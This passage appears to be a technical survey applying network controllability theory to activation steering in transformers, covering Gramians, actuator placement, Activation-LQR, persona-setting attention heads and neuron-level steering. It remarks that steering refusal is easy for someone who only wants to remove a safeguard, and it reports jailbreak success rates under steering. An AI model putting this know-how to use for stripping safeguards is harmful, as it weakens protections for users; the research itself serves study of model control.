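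A ring can have the same advantage as the one-way chain. In *The Role of Diameter in the Controllability of Complex Networks*, Bianchin, Pasqualetti and Zampieri found that a single node can control a ring with suitably asymmetric weights using energy that stays below a fixed limit, however large the ring. The exception is narrow because it depends on the diameter (the longest distance between any two nodes) growing in proportion to the number of nodes. For a class of networks that includes all trees, they proved that the energy grows exponentially whenever the diameter grows more slowly than that and the number of control nodes is fixed. Baggio and Zampieri (2023), in *Controllability of Large-Scale Networks*, later gave conditions under which the energy grows exponentially with a single input, and formulas for the rate. Predicting the energy therefore requires knowing whether signals die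 out as they cross the network, as well as how many nodes it has.

### The longest control chain

Choosing the fewest driver nodes tends to lengthen that path. In *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015) tested this by computing the actual inputs for networks whose drivers came from maximum matching. They called a network practically controllable if its Gramian was far enough from singular that the computed inputs could bring the network close to its target despite rounding errors.

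In random networks of 100 nodes, Chen and colleagues varied how often links pointed from less connected nodes to more connected ones. When the two directions were about equally common, the networks needed the fewest drivers, but control was also most likely to fail. At that balance, only about 10% of networks with an average of four links per node were practically controllable, and almost none with six or eight were. Even among the practically controllable networks, the energy required varied enormously, with a long tail of networks that needed very large amounts. Chen and colleagues describe the energy required by a minimum set of drivers as often "unbearably large".

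They trace most of the energy needed for control to the longest control chain, which is the shortest path from a driver to the farthest node. Adding one node to this chain can multiply the energy by several orders of magnitude, so the longest chain usually accounts for nearly all of the total. When there are fewer drivers, each has to reach nodes that are farther away.

Adding an input near the middle of the chain greatly reduces the energy needed to control it. In the chain with weights of 1/2, a second input at node 11 of 20 leaves two chains of ten, and the worst-case energy falls from 275 billion to about 262,000. Chen and colleagues found that one extra input reduced the energy by nearly seven orders of magnitude in their own chain. The rank condition doesn't require the extra input, because the first input already satisfies it.

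They also tested 18 of the real networks that Liu and colleagues had analysed. With drivers from maximum matching, 15 were practically uncontrollable. Some nodes never reached their targets, and giving those nodes their own inputs made 17 of the 18 networks controllable. Where the energy was still very high, adding inputs in the middle of the longest chains cut it by several more orders of magnitude. The failures in these tests are partly due to the limits of computer arithmetic, but higher precision fixed only a few of them.

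The effort needed to control a brain network can depend heavily on where the input is placed. Alizadeh Darbandi, Fornito and Ghasemi (2024), in *The impact of input node placement*, scanned seven healthy adults and built a network of 90 regions for each, with links where the scans showed connecting fibres. After they removed a few isolated regions, an input to any single region could in theory control the rest. The regions that required the least effort were mostly hubs within three links of every other region, while those that required the most were poorly connected and up to five links away from the farthest region. In one brain, their measure of effort was about 4,000 times higher for the worst region than for the best.

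Choosing hubs stopped working well when Alizadeh Darbandi and colleagues allowed several inputs. The brain's hubs are mostly connected to one another, so a second hub reaches many of the same regions as the first. To put every region within one link of an input, they needed inputs at 8% to 12% of the regions when they chose the set well, but at 21% to 67% when they simply added the most connected region each time. The efficient sets mixed hubs with regions that had only a few links. By their measure, driving this roughly 10% of regions took about as little effort as driving all 90, a result that Ballotta and colleagues highlight in their survey.

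That measure is the weak point of the study. It is the trace of the Gramian, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, so the directions that are easiest to control can dominate it. In the three-node network, changing the leaves' shares from 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1 cuts the worst-case energy by a factor of 60, but raises the trace only from 3.41 to 3.82. If the leaves have no memory, the network is uncontrollable, yet the trace is still 3. Pasqualetti and colleagues warn against choosing control nodes by the trace for this reason. In their tests on power, social and epidemic networks, choosing nodes this way did worse than a method based on dividing the network into clusters.

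Alizadeh Darbandi and colleagues chose the trace because the more informative measures were too sensitive to rounding errors to compute. They also gave every link the same weight. The study is good evidence that spreading inputs out shortens control chains, but the claim that controlling 10% of regions is nearly as good as controlling all 90 may hold only for states that are easy to reach.

### Placing actuators under an energy limit

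Tzoumas, Rahimian and colleagues (2014), in *Minimal Actuator Placement with Bounds on Control Effort*, look for the smallest set of actuators that meets an energy requirement. They point out that it is wasteful to find a small set that makes the network controllable and then add actuators until the energy is acceptable, because the first actuators are chosen without regard to energy.

Their requirement concerns the states that the network can reach from zero with at most one unit of energy. These states fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant of W. In the three-node network with shares 0.5 and 0.4, that square root is 0.1 with a single actuator at the hub. Adding a second actuator raises it to about 1.24 on leaf 2 or about 1.22 on leaf 3, so leaf 2 is slightly better.

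Volume is closer to an average than to a worst case, because an ellipsoid can be very long in one direction and thin in another. Two directions with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01 give the same volume as two with eigenvalues of 1, but the hardest target takes 100 times as much energy to reach.

Finding the smallest set of actuators that guarantees a given volume is NP-hard, because the task becomes Olshevsky's controllability problem when the required volume is close to zero. Greedy selection by volume can also fail at the first step, because the volume is zero until the network becomes controllable. If that takes two actuators, every first choice gives zero volume, so there is no basis for choosing between them.

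Tzoumas and colleagues avoid this problem by rescaling W and adding a small number ε to each of its eigenvalues. The adjusted volume is never zero, and even an actuator that cannot control the network alone increases it. They prove that the logarithm of this volume has diminishing returns, a property that the distance to a single target lacks. Each actuator adds its own fixed matrix to W, which raises the logarithm less when W is already large. If ε is small enough, any set of actuators that meets the adjusted requirement also makes the network controllable.

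Greedy selection then uses at most on the order of log n times the minimum number of actuators, while missing the energy requirement by no more than a chosen margin. This holds if the eigenvalues do not become too extreme as n grows and the required volume is not too close to what actuators on every node would achieve. The log n factor matches the limit Olshevsky proved for controllability alone.

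The same algorithm can also work with a limit on the number of actuators. Tzoumas and colleagues run it repeatedly, raising the required volume when the solution stays within the limit and lowering it when it doesn't, until they reach nearly the largest volume the algorithm can achieve with that many actuators.

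## Whether the theorems hold inside a transformer

The theorems about control through few inputs describe a linear network that follows the same rule at every time step and can run for as many steps as it has nodes. A transformer meets none of these three conditions. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) treats a transformer's layers as time steps in a system whose rule varies, because each layer usually has its own weights, and whose horizon is finite, because the process stops at the last layer. An injection at layer 10 can affect later layers but not layers 1 to 9, which have already run.

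A rule that changes between steps can make control easier. Suppose both leaves of the three-node network retain 0.5 of their values, so that a single input at the hub cannot control them independently. If the hub feeds only leaf 2 in the second step and only leaf 3 in the third, the inputs 2, −1 and 0 bring leaf 2 to 1 and leaf 3 to −1 with an energy of 5. The network would not be controllable if either wiring stayed fixed.

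The early stop makes full control harder. Each injection along a chosen direction supplies one adjustable number, its strength. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each token's residual stream. One direction per layer therefore supplies 32 adjustable numbers, and the final vectors they can produce fill at most 32 of the 4,096 dimensions. Full control of even one token's final vector would take at least 128 directions at every layer. This argument holds even if the layers are nonlinear, as long as they respond smoothly to small changes.

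### A local linear model

Changing one behaviour takes far less than full control. To work out what a few injections can do, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, follow the last token's residual stream vector h from layer to layer:

h(k+1) = F_k(h(k)) + u(k)

Here F_k is everything layer k does to the vector, and u(k) is an injection. The injection doesn't change earlier tokens, because each token depends only on itself and the tokens before it.

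For small injections, a matrix A_k can stand in for F_k. This is the layer's Jacobian, which lists how much each number coming out of the layer changes per unit of change in each number going in. If δ(k) is the difference that steering has made so far, then

δ(k+1) ≈ A_k δ(k) + u(k)

This is the linear equation of control theory with a different A at every layer. Applying it repeatedly gives the change at the end of the model:

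δ(final) ≈ J_1 u(1) + J_2 u(2) + … + J_L u(L)

where J_k is the product of the Jacobians of all the layers after k. In this approximation the injections don't interact, so their effects simply add up.

If u(k) is a strength a_k times a fixed direction v_k, it reaches the end of the model as a_k c_k, where c_k = J_k v_k. The vectors c_k play the part of the columns of the controllability matrix, and the counterpart of the Gramian is

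W = c_1 c_1ᵀ + c_2 c_2ᵀ + … + c_L c_Lᵀ

Its large eigenvalues again correspond to changes that small injections can produce, and its zero eigenvalues to changes that the injections cannot produce at all. Most of the eigenvalues are zero because there are only 32 injections for 4,096 dimensions.

In a toy stream of two numbers, the first measures refusal and the second measures something that steering should leave unchanged, such as formality. The two available sites have c_1 = (3, 2) and c_2 = (4, 3), so the rows of W are (25, 18) and (18, 13). Raising refusal by 1 without changing formality takes strengths of 3 and −2, an energy of 13. If formality doesn't matter, strengths of 0.12 and 0.16 are enough, and the energy falls to 0.04, but formality rises by 0.72. Preventing the side effect takes 325 times as much energy because the two sites have nearly the same effect and the controller has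 to push them hard in opposite directions.

For refusal alone, only each site's gain matters, meaning the change in refusal per unit of strength. The gains here are 3 and 4. The least energy needed for a change of 1 is 1 divided by the sum of the squared gains, which is 1/25 with both sites and 1/16 with the second alone. The best few sites for one behaviour are therefore those with the largest gains, and any single site with a nonzero gain is enough. The difficulties that control theorists found in choosing a small set of inputs arise only when the goal includes keeping other behaviours fixed. Developers usually have that goal, but someone who only wants to remove a safeguard may not.

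*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) fits a small linear model of this kind for each prompt, using difference-of-means directions as the injections. The fitted model predicts the gain at each layer. It also yields low-energy schedules that spread an injection over several layers, and these schedules worked in the full transformer too.

A Gramian's meaning depends on where the inputs enter. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) computes one that measures how easily a network's ordinary input can influence each hidden neuron. The paper treats the network as static, with A set to zero, so there are no steps through depth. Its Gramian is relevant to people who control what goes into a model, while the sum above is relevant to people who can inject signals at intermediate layers.

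### How linear the layers are

Skifstad and colleagues tested whether one matrix per layer can be used for many prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, they computed Jacobians at 50 different activations for each layer and compared the few directions each Jacobian amplified most. They used a similarity score from 0 to 1, with random matrices as a baseline. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers. For prompts about a single concept (clouds), the score was around 0.5 in the middle layers. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

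This supports reusing a matrix in early and late layers more than in the middle layers, where Subramani and colleagues had the most success with steering vectors. The score also covers only the strongest directions, so it may miss a large component of a steering vector.

In their second test, Skifstad and colleagues measured the error of the linear approximation directly. If a layer is smooth, this error should grow roughly with the square of the displacement, so doubling an injection should quadruple it. They used this relationship to derive a bound on how far a steered activation can stray from its planned path. They then compared the bound with ten steered runs in each of three models, measuring the deviation relative to the typical size of activations at each layer. The deviation stayed below the bound throughout. However, they estimated the bound's constants from sampled runs, so it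 is not guaranteed to hold for other prompts. On Japanese prompts and prompts written to get around safeguards, the linearisation error grew and the bound became less informative, though the steering remained stable.

### Feedback at every layer

Activation-LQR, the steering method that Skifstad and colleagues built on this model, adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control engineering. The regulator chooses inputs that minimise a weighted sum of two costs, the squared distance from a target and the squared size of the inputs. At each layer, the method adds

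u(k) = (target − v_k · h(k)) K_k v_k

to the last token. The bracket measures how far the activation is from a chosen strength along v_k, the difference-of-means direction at that layer. The matrix K_k, computed in advance from the Jacobians, turns and scales the push to allow for what later layers will do to it. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, the method adds nothing if the activation is already on target.

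Skifstad and colleagues applied the method to eight open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 1,000 prompts from a collection that tends to elicit offensive text, repeated the test five times, and used a classifier to count toxic continuations. The method cut toxicity by a factor of about 5 to 110. They compared it with other steering methods, including a simpler feedback controller that aims at the same targets without using the Jacobians. They also reported perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder for another language model to predict. A very high value usually means that the text is incoherent.

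| Model | Toxic text, unsteered | Activation-LQR | Simple feedback | Perplexity, unsteered | Activation-LQR | Simple feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.40% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 8.9 | 11.9 | 192.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.40% | 0.12% | 0.66% | 9.0 | 22.4 | 375.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.26% | 0.14% | 0.20% | 8.3 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.72% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 8.6 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.64% | 1.12% | 2.32% | 7.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 |

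The two smallest of these models produced readable text when the controller accounted for later layers, and nonsense otherwise. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 32B, simple feedback worked almost as well as accounting for later layers. Good results from a feedback controller are also only weak evidence that its model of the system is accurate, because the controller remeasures the activation at every layer and can correct its errors. The Jacobian comparisons test linearity more directly.

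Steering Qwen 2.5 32B towards truthful answers raised its combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 55 to 85, but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 83% to 75%.

None of this tests how much control a few sites could provide. Activation-LQR acts at every layer and can push the state in any direction, so the rank condition holds after a single step and controllability is trivial. The experiment does show that a linear model can help coordinate many small pushes.

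### Dense wiring and nonlinear layers

We learn almost nothing about a transformer by counting its driver nodes. In a typical layer, every number in the residual stream can affect every other, so in Llama 3 8B each has about 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing links. The formula for large random networks, e^(−k/2), then gives a share of drivers so close to zero that one driver is enough. The residual stream's additive structure leads to the same answer, because each number carries over into the next layer and so has the self-link that Cowan and colleagues describe.

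The count would be the same for an untrained model with random weights, or for a version of the model that never refuses anything. It also assumes that the signal has thousands of steps in which to spread, when it has 32. Olshevsky's search for the fewest nodes depends on which eigenvectors involve which coordinates, and in a residual stream a rotation can change this without changing the model's behaviour.

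Because transformer layers are nonlinear, the local linear model is accurate only for small pushes. For example, adding a push of length 1 at right angles to an activation of length 5, then rescaling the result to length 1 in the next layer, gives a vector with a component of 0.196 along the push, close to the linear prediction of 0.2. A push of length 5 gives 0.71 instead of the predicted 1, and a push of length 20 gives 0.97 instead of 4. Past a certain point, pushing harder adds almost nothing along the chosen direction and mostly shrinks the rest of the activation.

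Attention can produce abrupt changes instead. It computes a score for each earlier token and turns the scores into weights with an exponential function. An injection that raises one token's score by 1 relative to another's multiplies the ratio of their weights by 2.7, and one that raises it by 5 multiplies the ratio by 148. An injection can therefore switch which token supplies the information. Each token's attention output also depends on the states of other tokens, as *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) stresses. The local model avoids this by changing only the last token and holding the earlier ones fixed. To model injections at every token of a 1,000-token prompt, its state would need about four million numbers.

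Amo Alonso and Pavone conclude that the layers are too high-dimensional and too nonlinear for linear tools to predict their behaviour. They recommend feedback at each layer that doesn't rely on a model of the later ones. A linear sensor reads a feature, such as negative sentiment, from the activation. If the reading falls outside a permitted range, the controller adds the shortest vector that brings it back to the edge of the range. This requires no assumptions about how the layers behave, but it guarantees only the reading. Whether the model then behaves as intended depends on how well the sensor captures that behaviour and on what later layers do.

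### Linear predictions for nonlinear networks

Critics of linear controllability had made a similar case about networks in biology. In *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, Jiang and Lai (2019) compared two ways of ranking nodes, mainly in networks of plants and pollinators, where each species benefits from its partners and the whole community can suddenly collapse.

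The nonlinear ranking came from simulating a collapsed community with one pollinator species held at a fixed abundance, and recording how strong the benefits between species had to become before the community recovered. A species ranked higher if holding it fixed let the community recover with weaker benefits. The linear ranking ignored the real dynamics and counted how often each species appeared in 1,000 generated sets of driver nodes, each of the smallest possible size. One of the networks had about 10¹² such sets.

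The two rankings were negatively correlated in most of the 43 networks and strongly positively correlated in only one, which had just six pollinators. Well-connected species were the most useful for recovery, while poorly connected ones appeared more often in the driver sets. In a yeast gene network, four genes could not restore activity at all, yet each appeared in more than 80% of the driver sets.

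These results make a strong case against using driver sets to find influential nodes, but nonlinearity is only part of the reason. The linear ranking is based on the task of bringing every species to any chosen abundance, while the simulations test a single change from collapse to recovery. The ranking of nodes could differ between those tasks even in a linear network. Changing whether a language model refuses a request resembles the second task, so driver sets would be a poor guide even if every layer were linear.

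The sharpest disagreement is over the roundworm *C. elegans*. Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017), in *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, modelled the worm's nervous system as a linear network with inputs at its sensory neurons. They used the model to pick out a neuron with no previously known role, and removing it affected the worm's movement.

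Jiang and Lai object that the neurons' signals are highly nonlinear and that the linear model gives implausible results. By their calculation, controlling the worm's 282 neurons and 97 muscle cells takes at least 101 inputs, but the worm has only 86 sensory neurons. Muscle cells appeared in driver sets almost twice as often as neurons, even though signals run from neurons to muscles. They also counted between a million and 100 million routes of up to seven links from the sensory neurons to each motor neuron, so no motor neuron stood out. They think stimulating sensory neurons at random could have revealed the same function without control theory.

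The experiment supports Yan and colleagues' prediction, which concerned how much control over the muscles is lost when a neuron is missing. That requires much less than full control of all 379 cells. The prominence of muscle cells is also not so strange, since they sit at the ends of the network and, like the leaves of the three-node example, can need inputs of their own. The figure of 101 inputs is therefore evidence against full control from the sensory neurons, but it doesn't refute the narrower prediction.

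For language models, the worm case suggests treating a linear model's ranking as a prediction and testing it by ablation. Ablation is easier in a transformer than in a worm, since researchers can remove any site and put it back.

### Treating the whole model as the system

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) ignores the layers and treats the entire model as the controlled system in a conversation. The state is the text so far, the input is the user's next message, and a measurement, such as a formality score between 0 and 1, summarises each reply. The reachable set from a given opening contains every score that some sequence of messages can produce. The system is controllable on a range of scores if the reachable set from every opening contains the whole range.

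Nobody can try every message, so Cheng and colleagues divide the scores into N bins and sample messages at random. A bin that comes up with probability p or more escapes m samples with probability at most (1 − p)^m. To keep the chance of missing any such bin below δ, it is therefore enough to take

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

samples, provided that this is at least N. A second bound gives the number of openings to test, k. If a score counts as controllable when at least a share 1 − α of openings can reach it, then

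k ≥ log(ε δ′) / log(1 − α)

where ε limits how much the estimate may wrongly include and δ′ is the chance of exceeding that limit. With ten bins, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, each opening takes 180 samples. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ′ = 0.05, the method needs 57 openings, or 10,260 conversations in total, for an overall confidence of about 90%. The chance of error for each opening has to be very small because 57 of them can go wrong.

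These bounds don't require linearity or knowledge of the model's internals, but they depend on how the experimenter samples the messages. The method treats a bin with a probability below p as negligible, so it can label a reply unreachable even though a rare message would produce it. The result is therefore useful for predicting what ordinary users can achieve, but weak as a safety guarantee against someone who searches for rare messages.

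Cheng and colleagues found that models were seldom fully controllable even on simple tasks. They asked three models with three to four billion parameters for stories of a given formality, and told them after each attempt whether it was too formal or too informal. Without examples, none could cover the whole range of formality within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not. The models often overshot, even though the feedback included the requested score and the score of their last story.

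The results varied greatly by task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers and strings of a given length. Larger Qwen models covered more of the formality range, but the 14-billion-parameter version still missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. All these experiments used prompts to steer the models. The framework could also handle activation steering, but these results do not measure how controllable a model is from its internal sites.

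In a 2026 overview, Amo Alonso and Pavone separate four sequences of steps: from token to token, from layer to layer, from one generated word to the next, and from one exchange with the outside world to the next. Injections into the residual stream act from layer to layer, while *GenCtrl* studies the sequence of exchanges, so a model could be easy to control in one sense and hard in the other. A second overview, *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes between methods that steer a finished model from the outside and architectures whose internal equations suit control theory directly. The main examples of these architectures are state-space models such as Mamba, which pass information along the text through a recurrence that is linear once the input has set its coefficients. Linear theory fits this recurrence much better than it fits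 attention.

### Which results carry over

Three results hold for a transformer as theorems. The number of adjustable strengths limits the dimension of the set that injections can reach in one pass, so a few directions cannot give full control. If a behaviour score varies smoothly and a site has a nonzero gain for it, a small enough push at that site can move the score either way. The sampling bounds of *GenCtrl* also hold, for the messages and measurement the experimenter chose.

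The Gramian and the methods for choosing actuators carry over as heuristics. They are exact for the local linear model, so they can suggest which layers to steer and how to divide the steering among them, but their suggestions have to be tested on the full model at the dose used. The hardness of minimal reachability is also relevant, because each injection contributes one fixed column in the local model. Finding the fewest columns that change one behaviour while leaving many others alone is the variable-selection problem behind that theorem, though a trained transformer need not be a worst case.

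Neither the driver-node counts nor the tendency of drivers to avoid hubs carries over to transformers. The law that control energy grows exponentially with network size doesn't apply either, because it assumes a stable network, and an injection into the residual stream need not die away. *Intrinsic Structure* found that the stream's norm grows with depth, so the injection may still lose influence as it becomes a smaller share of the stream.

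## Which internal sites have been found to govern behaviour

Control theory can suggest where to intervene in a transformer but can't guarantee that the intervention will work, so researchers have to find control points by experiment. They often describe these points as sparse, meaning that few units are involved, but they differ in what they count as a unit.

Take a residual stream of three numbers and three neurons that write along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Suppose the direction for formality is (1, 1, 1). Someone who injects this direction sets one number, its strength. Someone who wants the same push from neurons has to raise all three. Now suppose they raise only the first neuron. That changes a single neuron, but it takes three numbers to describe in a set of directions that includes the one for formality:

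(1, 0, 0) = 1/3 (1, 1, 1) + 1/2 (1, −1, 0) + 1/6 (1, 1, −2)

An intervention that is sparse in one set of units can be dense in another. In a real model, a steering vector usually has thousands of nonzero coordinates, and reproducing it could take thousands of neurons. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) points out that sparse autoencoder features are also dense in neurons, though they are sparse in the autoencoder's own dictionary.

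Directions are less definite units than neurons, because a model has a fixed set of neurons but infinitely many directions, and one direction can have several meanings. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that steers for four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each work for one task but steer for an unrelated task when added together. He set out to find such vectors, so ordinary steering vectors may have more consistent effects.

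### Attention heads that set the persona

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for where a persona enters the residual stream. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B six personas, three related to safety (evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination) and three to personality (humorous, passionate and a helpless "loser"). For each persona, they computed difference-of-means vectors in the stream and at the output of every attention and feed-forward layer.

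In both models, the persona's direction in the residual stream changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after one attention layer, and then hardly changed. Injections at that layer's output greatly strengthened the persona, while injections at the output of feed-forward layers had little effect. The only exception was hallucination in Qwen, which responded most to injections at the preceding attention layer.

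To divide the credit among the heads in that layer, Izawa and colleagues used a dot product. If c_i is head i's contribution to the persona vector and c is the sum of all the contributions, the head's score is

c_i · c

Suppose three heads contribute (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, −2). Their sum, c, is (4, 0), so their scores are 12, 4 and 0. The scores always add up to the squared length of c, here 16, so the first head supplies three quarters of the vector. In each real model, the same three heads had the highest scores for all six personas, out of 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B and 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads.

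Steering any one of the three heads strengthened the personas, though the most effective head varied by persona. Steering all three together also damaged the text less than steering the residual stream. A language model graded each reply from 0 to 100 for persona and for coherence, and Izawa and colleagues averaged the best persona scores achievable with coherence at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads scored 61, while steering the stream after the feed-forward layer, where researchers usually inject, scored 18. The heads came first in 20 of 24 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions came from strengthening safety-related personas in Llama. In one of these, hallucination, the heads scored 39, while injecting into the stream just after the attention layer scored 56.

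These tests show that the heads are enough to bring out a persona. To test whether the model also needs them, Izawa and colleagues instructed Qwen to adopt each persona and then zeroed its highest-scoring heads, one layer after another. The persona scores fell sharply, while coherence and general knowledge held steady. Zeroing random heads had no such effect. But the heads that produced this drop came from three layers, so the ablation does not fully support the claim that just three heads "independently govern" persona.

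The pattern was also less clear in two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, where several attention layers contained heads of this kind. Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models can spread a function over more layers. But the two models also differ in architecture from the smaller ones, so size may not be the reason.

Individual neurons, like attention heads, can affect which persona a model adopts. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online atlas, records how Qwen3-8B answered when asked who it was while each of its 442,368 feed-forward neurons was pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. The pushes were very large, often larger than the activation they were added to. The atlas also relies on a single question and on labels that were assigned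 by another language model and have not been checked by a human. Still, when 580 of the clearest cases were rerun under slightly different computing conditions, 536 gave the same result.

Thousands of neurons can therefore change the model's stated identity, which is hard to reconcile with three heads alone controlling it. Both results could be right if the neurons act through a few heads in later layers. Steering the neurons while the heads are ablated, ideally in the same model, could test this.

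### Selected coordinates and single units

Statisticians call a variable a mediator if one thing affects another through it, as a drug may prevent strokes by lowering blood pressure. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, treat the residual stream at one layer as the mediator between a prompt and the reply, and look for the coordinates that carry a given behaviour. Their method learns a direction v and a mask m together, from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The mask has a 1 for every coordinate to steer and a 0 for every coordinate to leave alone, so the steered activation is

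h + a (m ⊙ v)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. A penalty during training pushes entries of the mask towards zero, and it adjusts itself until a chosen share of them have got there.

Doan and colleagues report that in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, masks that kept 10% to 30% of the coordinates were 97% to 100% as effective as a dense vector at steering power-seeking, wealth-seeking and hallucination. When used to steer away from wealth-seeking, the sparse vectors lowered the score to about 1.1, compared with 1.4 for the dense one. Results were mixed for defence against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. At the weaker of two steering strengths, the attack success rate was 49% with the sparse vector and 82% with the dense one. At the stronger setting, the rate was 0% with the dense vector, while the paper has two figures for the sparse one, 2%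 and a range of 5% to 10%.

The experiment shows that dense steering vectors contain much that the behaviour doesn't need, but it doesn't establish that a small site governs the behaviour. Ten percent of Llama 2's 4,096 coordinates is about 410, and Doan and colleagues set that percentage in advance. Their theory also assumes that a small set of mediating coordinates exists. The number of coordinates depends on the basis, since rotating the residual stream leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but can turn a vector with 410 nonzero coordinates into one with thousands, or with only one. The experiment also leaves open whether the selected coordinates are special, since a vector trained on a random tenth of the 4,096 might do nearly as well.

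Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, go down to single numbers. When a list of numbers x enters a weight matrix, the output is

x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + …

where W_1, W_2 and so on are the matrix's columns. Changing one x_i therefore pushes the output along one fixed line. At the last matrix of a feed-forward layer, this is simply a neuron and the vector it writes. In an attention head, it is one entry of the head's output. Feng and colleagues call each column an atomic unit, because some researchers use "neuron" for a row of the matrix.

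The paper's main illustration uses Llama 2 7B, which answers a set of yes-or-no questions correctly 70.5% of the time without steering. Steering all 128 numbers in one head's output raised this to 71.6% with one established method and 73.7% with another. When the numbers were steered one at a time, some helped, some hurt and others made no difference. The best one raised accuracy to 74.5%. Steering four helpful numbers together did better still, and adding two harmful ones undid some of the gain. This is good evidence that a head contains a mixture of helpful and harmful numbers, though the best number was picked from about 32 that were tried, so part of its 0.8-point lead over steering the whole head may be luck.

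Trying every unit would take too long, so Feng and colleagues rank them by consistency. They run pairs of good and bad answers through the model and count how often each unit's value is higher on the good one. A unit scores 0.9 if its value is higher in 90 of 100 pairs or lower in 90 of 100. Steering at most 100 of the top-ranked units beat methods that steer hundreds or thousands of numbers at once, on tasks that included mathematics and open-ended writing. The ranking measures how well a unit distinguishes good answers from bad ones, which is related but not identical to how much the unit influences the answers.

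### What a neuron adds

Many researchers gave up on feed-forward neurons as a unit because a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. It adds the name John in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist.

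In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The same neuron could still add different concepts in different cases, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons each add only one concept. But the result is encouraging for using neurons as control points, because it suggests that a push along a neuron's vector seldom adds a second, unrelated concept.

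*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) then used these vectors for steering. An AI agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons in open-weight models based on the text that makes each one fire and what it contributes to the output. The chosen neurons' vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, which need labelled examples or a learned dictionary. Anyone with a model's weights already has several hundred thousand neuron vectors.

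Steering a behaviour successfully with a neuron's vector does not prove that the neuron governs that behaviour in normal use. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Injecting the vector adds it regardless of context, and can make it far stronger than the neuron ever would.

Two weeks earlier, the interpretability company Goodfire had published a study that was also favourable to neurons, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts Qwen model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role or one clearly dominant role, although some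 had a mixture of several. Given a short written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that made it fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) soon disputed the sparsity figure. It was a reply to Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the Goodfire study accompanies and which argued that researchers can study networks directly without first untangling them. The reply measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

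In the Qwen model that Goodfire tested, the share of neurons kept depends on how they are counted. It is 7.8% for the neurons in the chosen experts alone. The layers also have a shared expert that every token passes through. Tigges and colleagues left this expert untouched, and including it raises the share to about 18%. If all active neurons are ranked together, the share is 12%.

These percentages cover everything the model needs to predict a token, which can change completely from one token to the next, so they don't measure how many neurons control a particular behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues come closer to measuring that in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They traced the parts of a model that produce specific outputs and found that neurons give as sparse an account as the features of sparse autoencoders.

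### Tasks and facts

Changing only a few units can be enough to make a model perform a simple task, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word from English to French. A model usually infers such a task from examples in the prompt. Ernst and colleagues tried to get the same behaviour without examples by adding a fixed amount to each of a few units. They call these units neurons, but each is a single entry in the output of an attention head, not a feed-forward neuron like those Anthropic and Goodfire studied.

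The method first measures how much each unit's activation changes when the prompt includes ten examples. It multiplies that change by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the unit would raise the right answer's score, and keeps the units with the largest products. It then repeatedly recomputes the effects while pushing the selected units, swapping units in and out and adjusting how strongly each is pushed.

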